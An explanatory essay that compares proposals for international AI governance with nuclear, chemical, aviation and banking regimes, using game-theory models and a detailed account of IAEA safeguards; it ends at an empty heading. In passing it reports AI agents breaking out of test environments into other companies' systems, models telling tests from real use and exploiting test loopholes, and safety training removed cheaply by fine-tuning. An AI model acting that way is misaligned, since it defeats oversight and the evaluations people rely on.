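# The case for a global AI governance framework modelled on nuclear, chemical, aviation and financial-stability regimes

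## What is being proposed, and by whom?

A global AI governance framework would be a set of international rules for artificial intelligence, and the organisations that write them and check whether countries follow them. Governments have signed many declarations about AI, and the Council of Europe has opened a first binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature, but no agreement yet obliges AI developers everywhere to meet the same safety rules. Since 2021, legal scholars, former heads of state, UN officials and the heads of AI companies have proposed ways to fill that gap. Many of their proposals start from an existing organisation for another dangerous technology, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries use nuclear material peacefully.

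### Regimes, treaties and soft law

An international regime consists of the treaties, standards, organisations and habits through which states govern a subject. Its treaties bind only the states that join them. The Singapore legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, points out that international law generally restricts a state only in ways it has agreed to. Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as law, fills some of the gaps between treaties, but it requires little of states when harm crosses a border. On Chesterman's reading, if an AI system in one country polluted a river in the next, the home state would have to make reasonable efforts to prevent the damage and give a warning once it happened.

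Soft law consists of agreed rules that are not legally binding. States follow them because of review by other states, concern for their reputation or market pressure. Soft law can strongly influence what states do, and it can later become binding. The IAEA's safety standards are not binding, but governments rely on them when writing their own nuclear laws. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster exposed gaps in that arrangement, states added treaties, including one that requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

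Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Regulators are interested in compute because training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, and outsiders can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model can do.

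### The four regimes that serve as models

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the IAEA verifies that they comply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, almost every country has renounced chemical weapons and accepts inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at certain chemical plants. In civil aviation, states agree on safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that also audits how well each country supervises its airlines and airports. In banking, the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis, works with committees of regulators on standards that have no legal force in a country until it writes them into its own rules.

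### Information, a common floor, or binding limits

People who call for "an international AI agency" can mean very different things. The mildest version is a body for sharing information. Governments and companies tell it what they know about new models' abilities, safety test results and accidents, and it publishes what it learns or passes it on. Participants give up some secrecy but don't have to build anything differently.

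A proposal that goes further is for countries to agree on common minimum standards, such as testing a frontier model for certain dangers before release. National regulators would enforce them. The standards can be set by treaty, as in aviation, or by non-binding "soft law", as in banking.

Another proposal is for binding limits with inspections, in which a treaty bans certain systems or activities and outsiders check compliance. This version offers the most protection against a country that cheats, but it is also the hardest to get countries to accept, because inspections expose their commercial and military secrets. Chesterman describes this trade-off in international law generally: "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members."

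The phrase "an IAEA for AI" is ambiguous because the IAEA has kept a database on illicit trafficking in nuclear material since 1995, publishes safety standards, and sends inspectors. People who use the phrase may have in mind anything from a database to inspectors in data centres.

### Chesterman's agency and the calls of 2023

Chesterman presented his proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency at a Cambridge law conference in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Canada and France had already announced a panel of AI experts in 2018, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and it became the Global Partnership on AI. Chesterman thought such bodies were too weak and too narrow in membership to deal with a global problem.

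Chesterman's proposed agency would have a limited job. He regarded comprehensive global regulation of AI as unrealistic and probably undesirable, and he would leave most risks to national governments and to industry standards, which change faster than laws. The agency would uphold a few outright prohibitions, or "red lines". The main one concerns weaponised AI, which he defined narrowly as autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and more broadly as any AI system that poses a real risk of escaping control. He did not expect an immediate ban under the broader definition, but states might agree on the principle of human control and then periodically review whether research needed limits. Another red line would stop states from allowing AI systems that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Chesterman compared this to the transponders that identify aircraft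 in flight. The agency would also have milder functions, including a clearing house for information about rogue systems and a contact point in emergencies.

Chesterman borrowed mainly the IAEA's bargain, in which nuclear powers gave other countries access to civilian technology and those countries accepted checks that they were not building bombs. He hoped that the leading AI states might strike a similar deal with the rest, though he doubted that the United States and China were willing to accept outside constraint. He also acknowledged a practical weakness. An agency can enforce little if it cannot identify the offender, and tracing a rogue system back to its makers would take forensic work that he called "challenging — perhaps impossible".

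In 2023 the idea moved from law journals into politics. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote with two colleagues that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They had in mind an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but only for projects above a certain level of capability or compute. In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

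The Elders, a group of former presidents, prime ministers and UN officials, made the most specific proposal. Also in May 2023, they called for a new governance architecture for AI that would draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. They wanted a country or group of countries to ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission, the UN's committee of legal experts, draft a treaty establishing an AI safety agency. This route is legally respectable but could be slow. According to Chesterman, the commission worked for half a century on its articles about when a state is responsible for a wrongful act.

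### The proposals of 2026

Three years later, some proposals were milder than the original idea and others were harder. Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, made one of the harder proposals in June 2026. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, published in The Irish Times, he proposed a disarmament pact between the United States and China, which he said would make everyone feel more secure. Only those two countries would need to sign at first, whereas an agency modelled on the IAEA would need most of the world to join. Wolf calls the pact sensible and sees one hopeful sign in people's fear of the economic and social upheaval ahead, which could make room for regulation.

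A week after Wolf's column appeared, G7 leaders met at Évian, France, with the heads of the largest Western AI companies, including Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The companies had offered common standards. A commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank, urged the G7 to accept the offer but make the standards enforceable, which would amount to shared minimum standards for a small group of rich democracies.

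Altman followed in July with a call for a "simple framework". *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) describes his proposal as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. This differs considerably from the inspecting authority he had described in 2023. Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had both sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, objected mainly that Altman had left the UN out. They argued that most countries will never build a frontier model but will live with the consequences in their schools, hospitals and labour markets, and so need a say in how AI is governed.

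Chesterman and Hall proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, reusing the name from Chesterman's 2021 proposal but giving the agency a different role. It would not license every model. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators, and give states and companies a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. The article does not mention the red lines that were the point of the earlier agency. A coalition of willing states could start the new one without a universal treaty, led by middle powers such as Britain, France, Singapore, India and Japan, and the United States and China could join later. In 2021 Chesterman had criticised proposals to begin with a less formal organisation because they lacked enforcement powers and universal ambition, but five years later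 he and Hall wrote that "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". The change seems to reflect a judgement about what states will accept rather than a belief that the dangers have shrunk, since the two say the risks "are no longer speculative".

Others still wanted limits, including Guterres, who opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July with an appeal for far-reaching worldwide controls, as Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reported. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines with independent verification. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) discussed his speech alongside the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal that had given governments until the end of 2026 to agree on binding limits and a body to enforce them. Governments had not done so when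 Türk spoke. A week later Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, addressed the distrust between the United States and China in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), proposing a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would need enough evidence that the other was also holding back, without having to believe in its good faith.

Two days after Wagman's article, *TIME* published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. In 2024, as chair of the Elders, Robinson had already said that voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries would not be enough, and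 called for "binding, globally agreed regulations".

The Elders as a group have since become less specific. On 27 March 2026, they joined a group of AI scientists and other public figures in issuing *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. In it they demand regulation and a more inclusive dialogue with an essential role for the UN, but do not name a new agency. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of their current priorities, the Elders speak of working "towards a global norm-setting body", which sounds closer to shared minimum standards than to inspections. They ask there for a legally binding instrument only for autonomous weapons.

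### The World Internet Conference paper

The longest of these proposals is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The project's leaders were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from the World Internet Conference and other Chinese institutions. Dozens of others contributed or commented, including Hall, staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, and academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. No American AI developer is listed. Hall and Zeng also both signed the Elders' call in March, so the support for these proposals comes from a smaller circle than the number of documents suggests.

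Zeng and his colleagues want a global platform under the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly. They argue for it partly on grounds of participation, citing the UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states had joined none of seven recent international initiatives on AI governance. The paper also has a political slant. They blame export controls and "small cliques" of countries for the fragmentation of AI governance, and they adopt the Chinese government's phrase about a community with a shared future for humankind. Most of the practical recommendations do not depend on these political positions.

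Those recommendations span all three strengths. On information, they include a network that tracks new models across borders, regular joint tests of what frontier models can do, and early warning of new risks. The common floor would consist of a shared way to classify risks, safety standards that experts revise on a fixed schedule, and mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results or certificates. Binding obligations would come last, introduced "gradually" through international conventions. Until then, commitments would be soft law, and the main penalty for a country that broke them would be damage to its reputation.

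The authors borrow from nuclear safety, aviation and shipping, climate science, trade and public health. They mention chemical weapons only in one line of an appendix and do not mention the financial-stability bodies. They also warn against copying any existing institution wholesale, because AI develops faster and spreads across more fields than the technologies those institutions were built for.

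One recommendation goes well beyond information and standards, proposing that countries be able to act together at once when a risk looks catastrophic to suspend hazardous research, freeze its funding or halt a dangerous deployment. The precedent cited is the World Health Organization's emergency committees. These committees advise the director-general, who can issue recommendations, but neither can order a government to stop anything. An AI body with the power to halt research inside a member state would need far more authority.

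## What does AI share with nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and banking?

Advocates of a global regime for AI argue that it shares the features that led governments to cooperate on nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and banking, though few of them think a language model is much like a reactor or an airliner. They say that AI's harms cross borders, it has both peaceful and harmful uses, outsiders cannot judge its safety unaided, a few suppliers dominate it, and a country that regulates it alone fears losing business to laxer ones. If all five premises hold, national laws will leave gaps that only an agreement between states can fill. Some AI companies reason similarly. Microsoft, which published a book of case studies on international regimes in 2024, concluded that AI needs industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance, the same three layers as aviation and finance.

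### Harm that crosses borders

Fallout from Chernobyl drifted across Europe, and the collapse of the American bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 froze lending in countries whose regulators had no authority over the bank. AI can do harm at a distance even more easily. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model has users all over the world as soon as its developer puts it online. Fraudsters can send AI-written messages to people in any country, and a terrorist could release a germ far from where an AI system helped design it.

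Some of this has now happened. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from GovAI, an AI policy research institute, describes AI agents that broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the incident came under different rules in Europe and California. The company notified the European Union's authorities, while California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

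Still, much of the harm from AI stays within one country. A biased hiring tool hurts people in the country where employers use it, and that country can ban it. Even the figures on cyberattacks are less clear than advocates suggest. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a European count of 11,079 attacks in the year to June 2024, of which 322, or about 3 per cent, hit more than one EU member state. The count leaves out attacks that came from abroad but hit a single country, and it includes attacks that had nothing to do with AI, so it is weak evidence of how often AI harm crosses borders. The premise that harm crosses borders supports international rules for a limited class of severe harms much better than it supports them for AI in general.

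### Peaceful and harmful uses

Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and factories make plastics with phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War. AI also has both peaceful and harmful uses. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. The list included the nerve agent VX and many molecules that the system predicted would be far deadlier.

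Nearly every technology has some military use, but states have managed to control only some of them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) attributes the difference to two properties: how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is widely used, a close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets. Uranium enrichment looks much the same whether it is for fuel or for weapons, but a country has few enrichment plants, and inspectors can examine them without seeing much else. AI presents both problems, because the same general-purpose model can serve an insurance office and an army, and both will use it widely. States have reason to want checks on each other's AI because of its military uses, but they may refuse because the checks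 could expose unrelated secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, though this leaves room for agreements on particular uses.

### What outsiders cannot judge

Airline passengers cannot inspect the engines and depositors cannot audit the bank, so public authorities do it for them. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, wants people to have similar grounds for trusting AI, and thinks it may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of safeguards and standards (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). At present, outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent break-ins from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, although several jurisdictions already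 had mandatory reporting.

Even experts cannot reliably judge a model's safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed. Aviation inspectors don't have this problem, because inspecting a wing does not change whether it is cracked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar comparison with arms treaties, whose inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet offer evidence that their whole field would accept. An official certificate for a model could therefore be wrong, yet it would still make people trust the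 model more.

### A few suppliers

Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, which makes regulators' work easier. In AI, production is most concentrated in hardware. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares these chips with nuclear material because both are dual-use, expensive and countable, and both come through a supply chain with few producers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between the two would cover about nine-tenths of it, but either could make the agreement fail by staying out.

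Emery-Xu and colleagues see another advantage in companies, rather than states, building the leading AI systems. States often break treaties without being punished, but even a country with almost no AI industry can fine a multinational.

However, controlling chips mostly means controlling training. Running a trained model takes far less compute, so many firms and states can use even the most advanced systems once they obtain the model, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Smuggling also weakens control over chips. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. Some researchers want cloud companies to check their customers as banks do, but those checks would not cover a developer that uses its own data centre.

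### The price of regulating alone

If a government requires expensive tests, AI developers may move to a country that doesn't. Bank regulators had the same worry before they agreed on common capital standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how each company has an interest in spending less on safety to go faster, although all would be better off if none did. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds a similar pattern among governments, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments say they support responsible AI, then delay or weaken actual limits for fear of losing the race.

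A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. Two states each choose strict or lax testing of new models, and each scores the outcome by whatever mix of safety and prosperity it values. If both are strict, each scores 3. If both are lax, each scores 2. If only one is lax, it attracts the other's developers and scores 4, while the strict state scores 1.

If the other state is strict, a state gets 4 from being lax and 3 from being strict. If the other state is lax, those payoffs fall to 2 and 1. Being lax is better by 1 in either case, so both states choose it and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, and states can't escape it just by understanding it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) discusses the same trap in arms races, where states that all prefer peace keep arming because none can credibly commit to stopping.

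If other countries impose a penalty, *p*, on any lax state, a lax state scores 4 − *p* against a strict state and 2 − *p* against another lax one. A strict state still scores 3 and 1 in those cases, so strictness is the better choice whatever the other state does, as long as *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a lax state scores 2.5 when it could have scored 3, or 0.5 when it could have scored 1.

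All this assumes that other states impose the penalty. If a state expects only an even chance of a penalty of 1.5, its expected loss is 0.75 and laxity is again the better choice. To deter laxity, the chance would have to be greater than two in three. A country that closes its market to a lax state also loses trade itself, so it would rather leave punishment to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of membership, so that a country that failed to punish could lose its own good standing.

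States that deal with each other for years may not need a formal penalty to deter breaches. Each could keep its rules strict as long as the others do, and relax them permanently after a breach. A state that cheated would gain one unit in the first year and lose one in every later year, which does not benefit any state that values each year at least half as much as the one before. But this threat works only if other states can see a breach, and developers test their models in private.

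### Why definitions come more easily

Choosing a common format for incident reports is a coordination game. Two states that use the same format can pool their data and each get a payoff of 2, while different formats leave each with 0. Once both use the same format, neither has a reason to switch, so the agreement holds without inspectors or penalties. *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), by the political scientist Arthur Stein, distinguishes coordination, which is self-enforcing, from collaboration, which requires ways to catch cheats and secure compliance. Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticised the habit of treating every problem of international cooperation as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

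Countries should therefore find it easier to agree on definitions than on restrictions, and a little evidence suggests that they do. *Both eyes open* (2023) reports research which found that only technical standards for AI had been adopted internationally. Ethical standards had failed, apparently because countries' values differed too much. At a virtual leaders' meeting in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The pilot would be voluntary and would start with the easier task of agreeing on shared categories of incident (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). The meeting's hosts, Norway and Finland, promised talks between experts but set no timetable.

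Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting problems into these two types. He argues that nearly every agreement involves both, because states first bargain over which deal to make and then have to enforce it. Suppose format A is now worth 3 to the first state and 1 to the second, format B is worth the reverse, and a mismatch is still worth nothing to either. Neither state would abandon a format once they had settled on one, but each has a reason to hold out for its favourite. That reason is stronger the longer they expect to live with the choice.

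Fearon counts air traffic guidelines among the very few agreements that may largely enforce themselves. An AI reporting format would only partly enforce itself. A country gives up little by using the format, but it can lose a good deal by filling it in honestly when one of its own companies has failed, which creates a temptation to cheat.

### The five technologies compared

The entries in this table are rough judgements about each field as a whole.

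| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aviation | Banking | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traceability | High: inspectors can weigh and measure the material | Medium: a sample identifies a chemical but not its purpose | High: aircraft have registrations and transponders | Low, but banks keep records | Medium for chips, very low for models |
| Cost of copying | Very high | Moderate: many recipes are public, but plants cost money | Very high | Low for a financial product, high for a bank | Almost nothing for a trained model |
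| Speed of change | Decades | Years to decades | Decades | Months to years | Months |
| Private ownership | Mixed, under close state control | Mostly private | Mostly private, with some state airlines | Mostly private, with large state banks in some countries | Mostly private |
| Agreement on the harm | High | High | Very high | High since 2008 | Low for the gravest risks |
| Number of producers | About 30 countries with power reactors | Thousands of firms | Two main makers of large airliners | Thousands of banks, about 30 of them globally important | A handful at the frontier, many more who adapt models |

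AI is an outlier in only some rows of the table. Private firms dominate most of the other industries too, and aviation has fewer big manufacturers than AI has frontier developers. AI differs most in how easily it can be copied, how fast it develops and how much people agree about the harm.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. They are stored in computer files, and a copy works as well as the original. Stealing the weights is therefore enough to obtain the model, unlike stealing the plans of a reactor, which would still have to be built.

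Many AI developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases such models itself. They add that after release the developer cannot see who is using the model or make anyone install a corrected version if it finds a flaw, and that users can remove the safeguards and share the altered model. Aviation authorities, by contrast, can ground every aircraft of a faulty type.

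Removing an AI model's safeguards can be very cheap. In an experiment that Gomes describes, researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to an open model and to a closed one that OpenAI let customers adapt, so keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lag the best closed ones by around three months on average. If so, a treaty that restrained only the leading closed developers might delay a dangerous ability by about three months, after which anyone could download an open model with a similar ability.

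There are still good reasons not to ban open release. Outside researchers can examine open models properly, hospitals can run them without sending patients' data elsewhere, and speakers of smaller languages can adapt them. For countries without large data centres, open weights may be the most realistic route to AI of their own. Gomes argues that restrictions may simply move the risk, as users who lose access turn to smuggled chips or unmonitored providers. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest models still take substantial compute and skill to run and modify, so mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them.

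Any control would have to come before release, while the developer still holds the only copy. Tse and colleagues accept this and propose testing models before an open release, with precautions required at a lower level of danger than for a closed model.

### Change within months

A safety rule for an aircraft design can stay useful for decades because airlines keep flying old designs, but AI systems change faster. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Newer models have since gone well beyond that. A treaty that listed dangerous abilities by name could be out of date before countries had ratified it.

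Compute thresholds also become outdated. EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers keep learning to build more capable models with less compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost, despite American restrictions on chip exports. Gomes points out that small models that run on ordinary computers may escape the EU law's strictest duties.

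International institutions move slowly. The nuclear regime took decades to build and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, still has significant gaps. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, early rules may miss the real dangers, while rules that wait for better evidence arrive when people less willing to accept them already have the technology. Of the four older fields, banking faces the most similar problem, and its regulators can revise their soft law without a new treaty. An AI agreement would probably need the same flexibility, so the treaty would fix the duties and a technical committee would set the numbers.

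### Disagreement about the danger

The harm from a plane crash is undisputed, but there is less agreement about the harms of AI. Bengio and colleagues distinguish AI's well-documented harms, such as scams, from those that remain uncertain but could be severe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them contrast today's lack of consensus about AI with the broad agreement after Hiroshima about what the bomb could do.

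This disagreement can change which game the states are playing. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) are an example. In each round, two safe players get 1 each, and two unsafe players get 2 each. When an unsafe player faces a safe one, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe player gets 0.6. In this game, which game theorists call a Deadlock, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so there is no bad outcome for an agreement to fix.

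The risk of losing everything by the end makes the race a dilemma. Over the whole race, players who are always safe can expect a payoff of 59 each. Players who are always unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that a player's own recklessness ends in ruin. The two payoffs are equal when *r* is 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Two governments could therefore disagree about a treaty even if they agreed on everything else about AI. One that put the risk at 5 per cent would expect 64.6 from an unsafe race and see no point in a treaty, while one that put it at 30 per cent would expect 47.6 and want a treaty badly. The 13 per cent threshold comes from the experiment's made-up payoffs and is not an estimate of the real risk, but the real dispute also depends on how large each government thinks the risk is.

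Diplomacy alone may not produce global rules for AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore.

### What an analogy can prove

An existing regime can prove that states will accept a measure, as when governments let foreign inspectors into chemical plants full of commercial secrets. Older regimes also provide concepts and working mechanisms to adapt. Hatz adds that the differences between two technologies can be as instructive as the similarities. If nuclear inspection depends on measuring physical material, inspecting software the same way will probably fail, while counting chips is more likely to work.

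An analogy cannot prove that an institution would work for AI, or even that the institution caused the good results in its own field. As Hatz notes, there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can compare it with one that had no inspectors. Four precedents are better than one, but advocates chose these four partly because they work. They could have chosen the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. It covers a technology that is dual-use, spreads easily and is very hard to monitor, and in those respects AI is closer to biology than to aviation.

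## What does the nuclear regime do, and could it be done for AI?

The nuclear regime lets most countries have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, and gives other countries a way to check that they comply. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of both. Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" propose tracking advanced chips in a similar way.

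### The treaty's bargain

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. It opened in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep their weapons but must not pass them on, and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology. Members may export nuclear material to these countries only if safeguards will cover it, so a country that refuses inspection finds it hard to buy fuel.

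The five nuclear-weapon states face much lighter checks. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency covers only selected facilities in these states, under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and safeguards there apply only to particular sites and items. This arrangement would suit AI badly, because other countries would most want to check the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI.

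Cameron (2020), in the journal *Daedalus*, describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of several agreements through which Washington and Moscow dealt with dangers that worried them both. He cites the scholar Hedley Bull, who thought these agreements served a joint interest in keeping "the existing distribution of power". In 1946 the United States had proposed a bolder scheme, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. According to the research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

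### How safeguards work

A country begins by declaring what it has. Under the rules in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, a government must report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. It then describes the layout, the amounts and forms of nuclear material, and the material's planned route through the building. Inspectors compare the finished plant with this description. Full safeguards start once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they don't cover ore in a mine.

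The agency then audits the plant's material by checking that opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments, equals closing stock. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg should have 120 kg left. If the operator can find only 118 kg, the other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for".

How much that matters depends on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that the agency thinks could be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. The missing 2 kg of plutonium is a quarter of a significant quantity and may be a measurement error. In a large plant, though, measurement errors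 alone can add up to more than a significant quantity. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Accounts can also be false, so inspectors seal containers and equipment and install cameras. Anyone who moves material between visits is then likely to leave evidence. The agency plans for specific tricks, such as replacing fuel rods with dummies or borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are counting.

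The timing of inspections depends on how fast a country could turn its material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In its 2001 glossary, the agency aimed to detect a diversion within one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. It allowed more time in countries where it had already concluded that nothing was hidden. Even the one-month goal is too slow for metal, since a country could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the detection deadline.

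All these steps check what a country has declared. In the early 1990s inspectors found nuclear material and activities that several countries had not declared, so the agency sought wider powers. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which is voluntary. A country that accepts it must report more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and let inspectors visit places outside its declared plants. If they find no sign of hidden material anywhere, the agency can conclude that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999.

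When a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those five members are also the countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

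Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were checking the material it had declared, and they learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium declaration did not match their samples, and their agency's board reported it to the Security Council the next year. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

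The dispute with Iran has lasted longer. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the board first reported Iran in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions, but they returned in 2025.

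On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation. It later let inspectors into undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. In June 2026 the board demanded access and an account of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, but did not yet report Iran to the Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear* (2026). The Arms Control Association counts this demand as another finding of non-compliance. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible".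 The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China are opposed.

The case of Iraq led to better inspections, but there is no similar technical remedy for the cases of North Korea and Iran. In both, the agency detected and reported a problem, and the outcome then depended on what the great powers were willing to do. An AI agency that reported violations to the Security Council would be even weaker, because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

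### Counting chips instead of uranium

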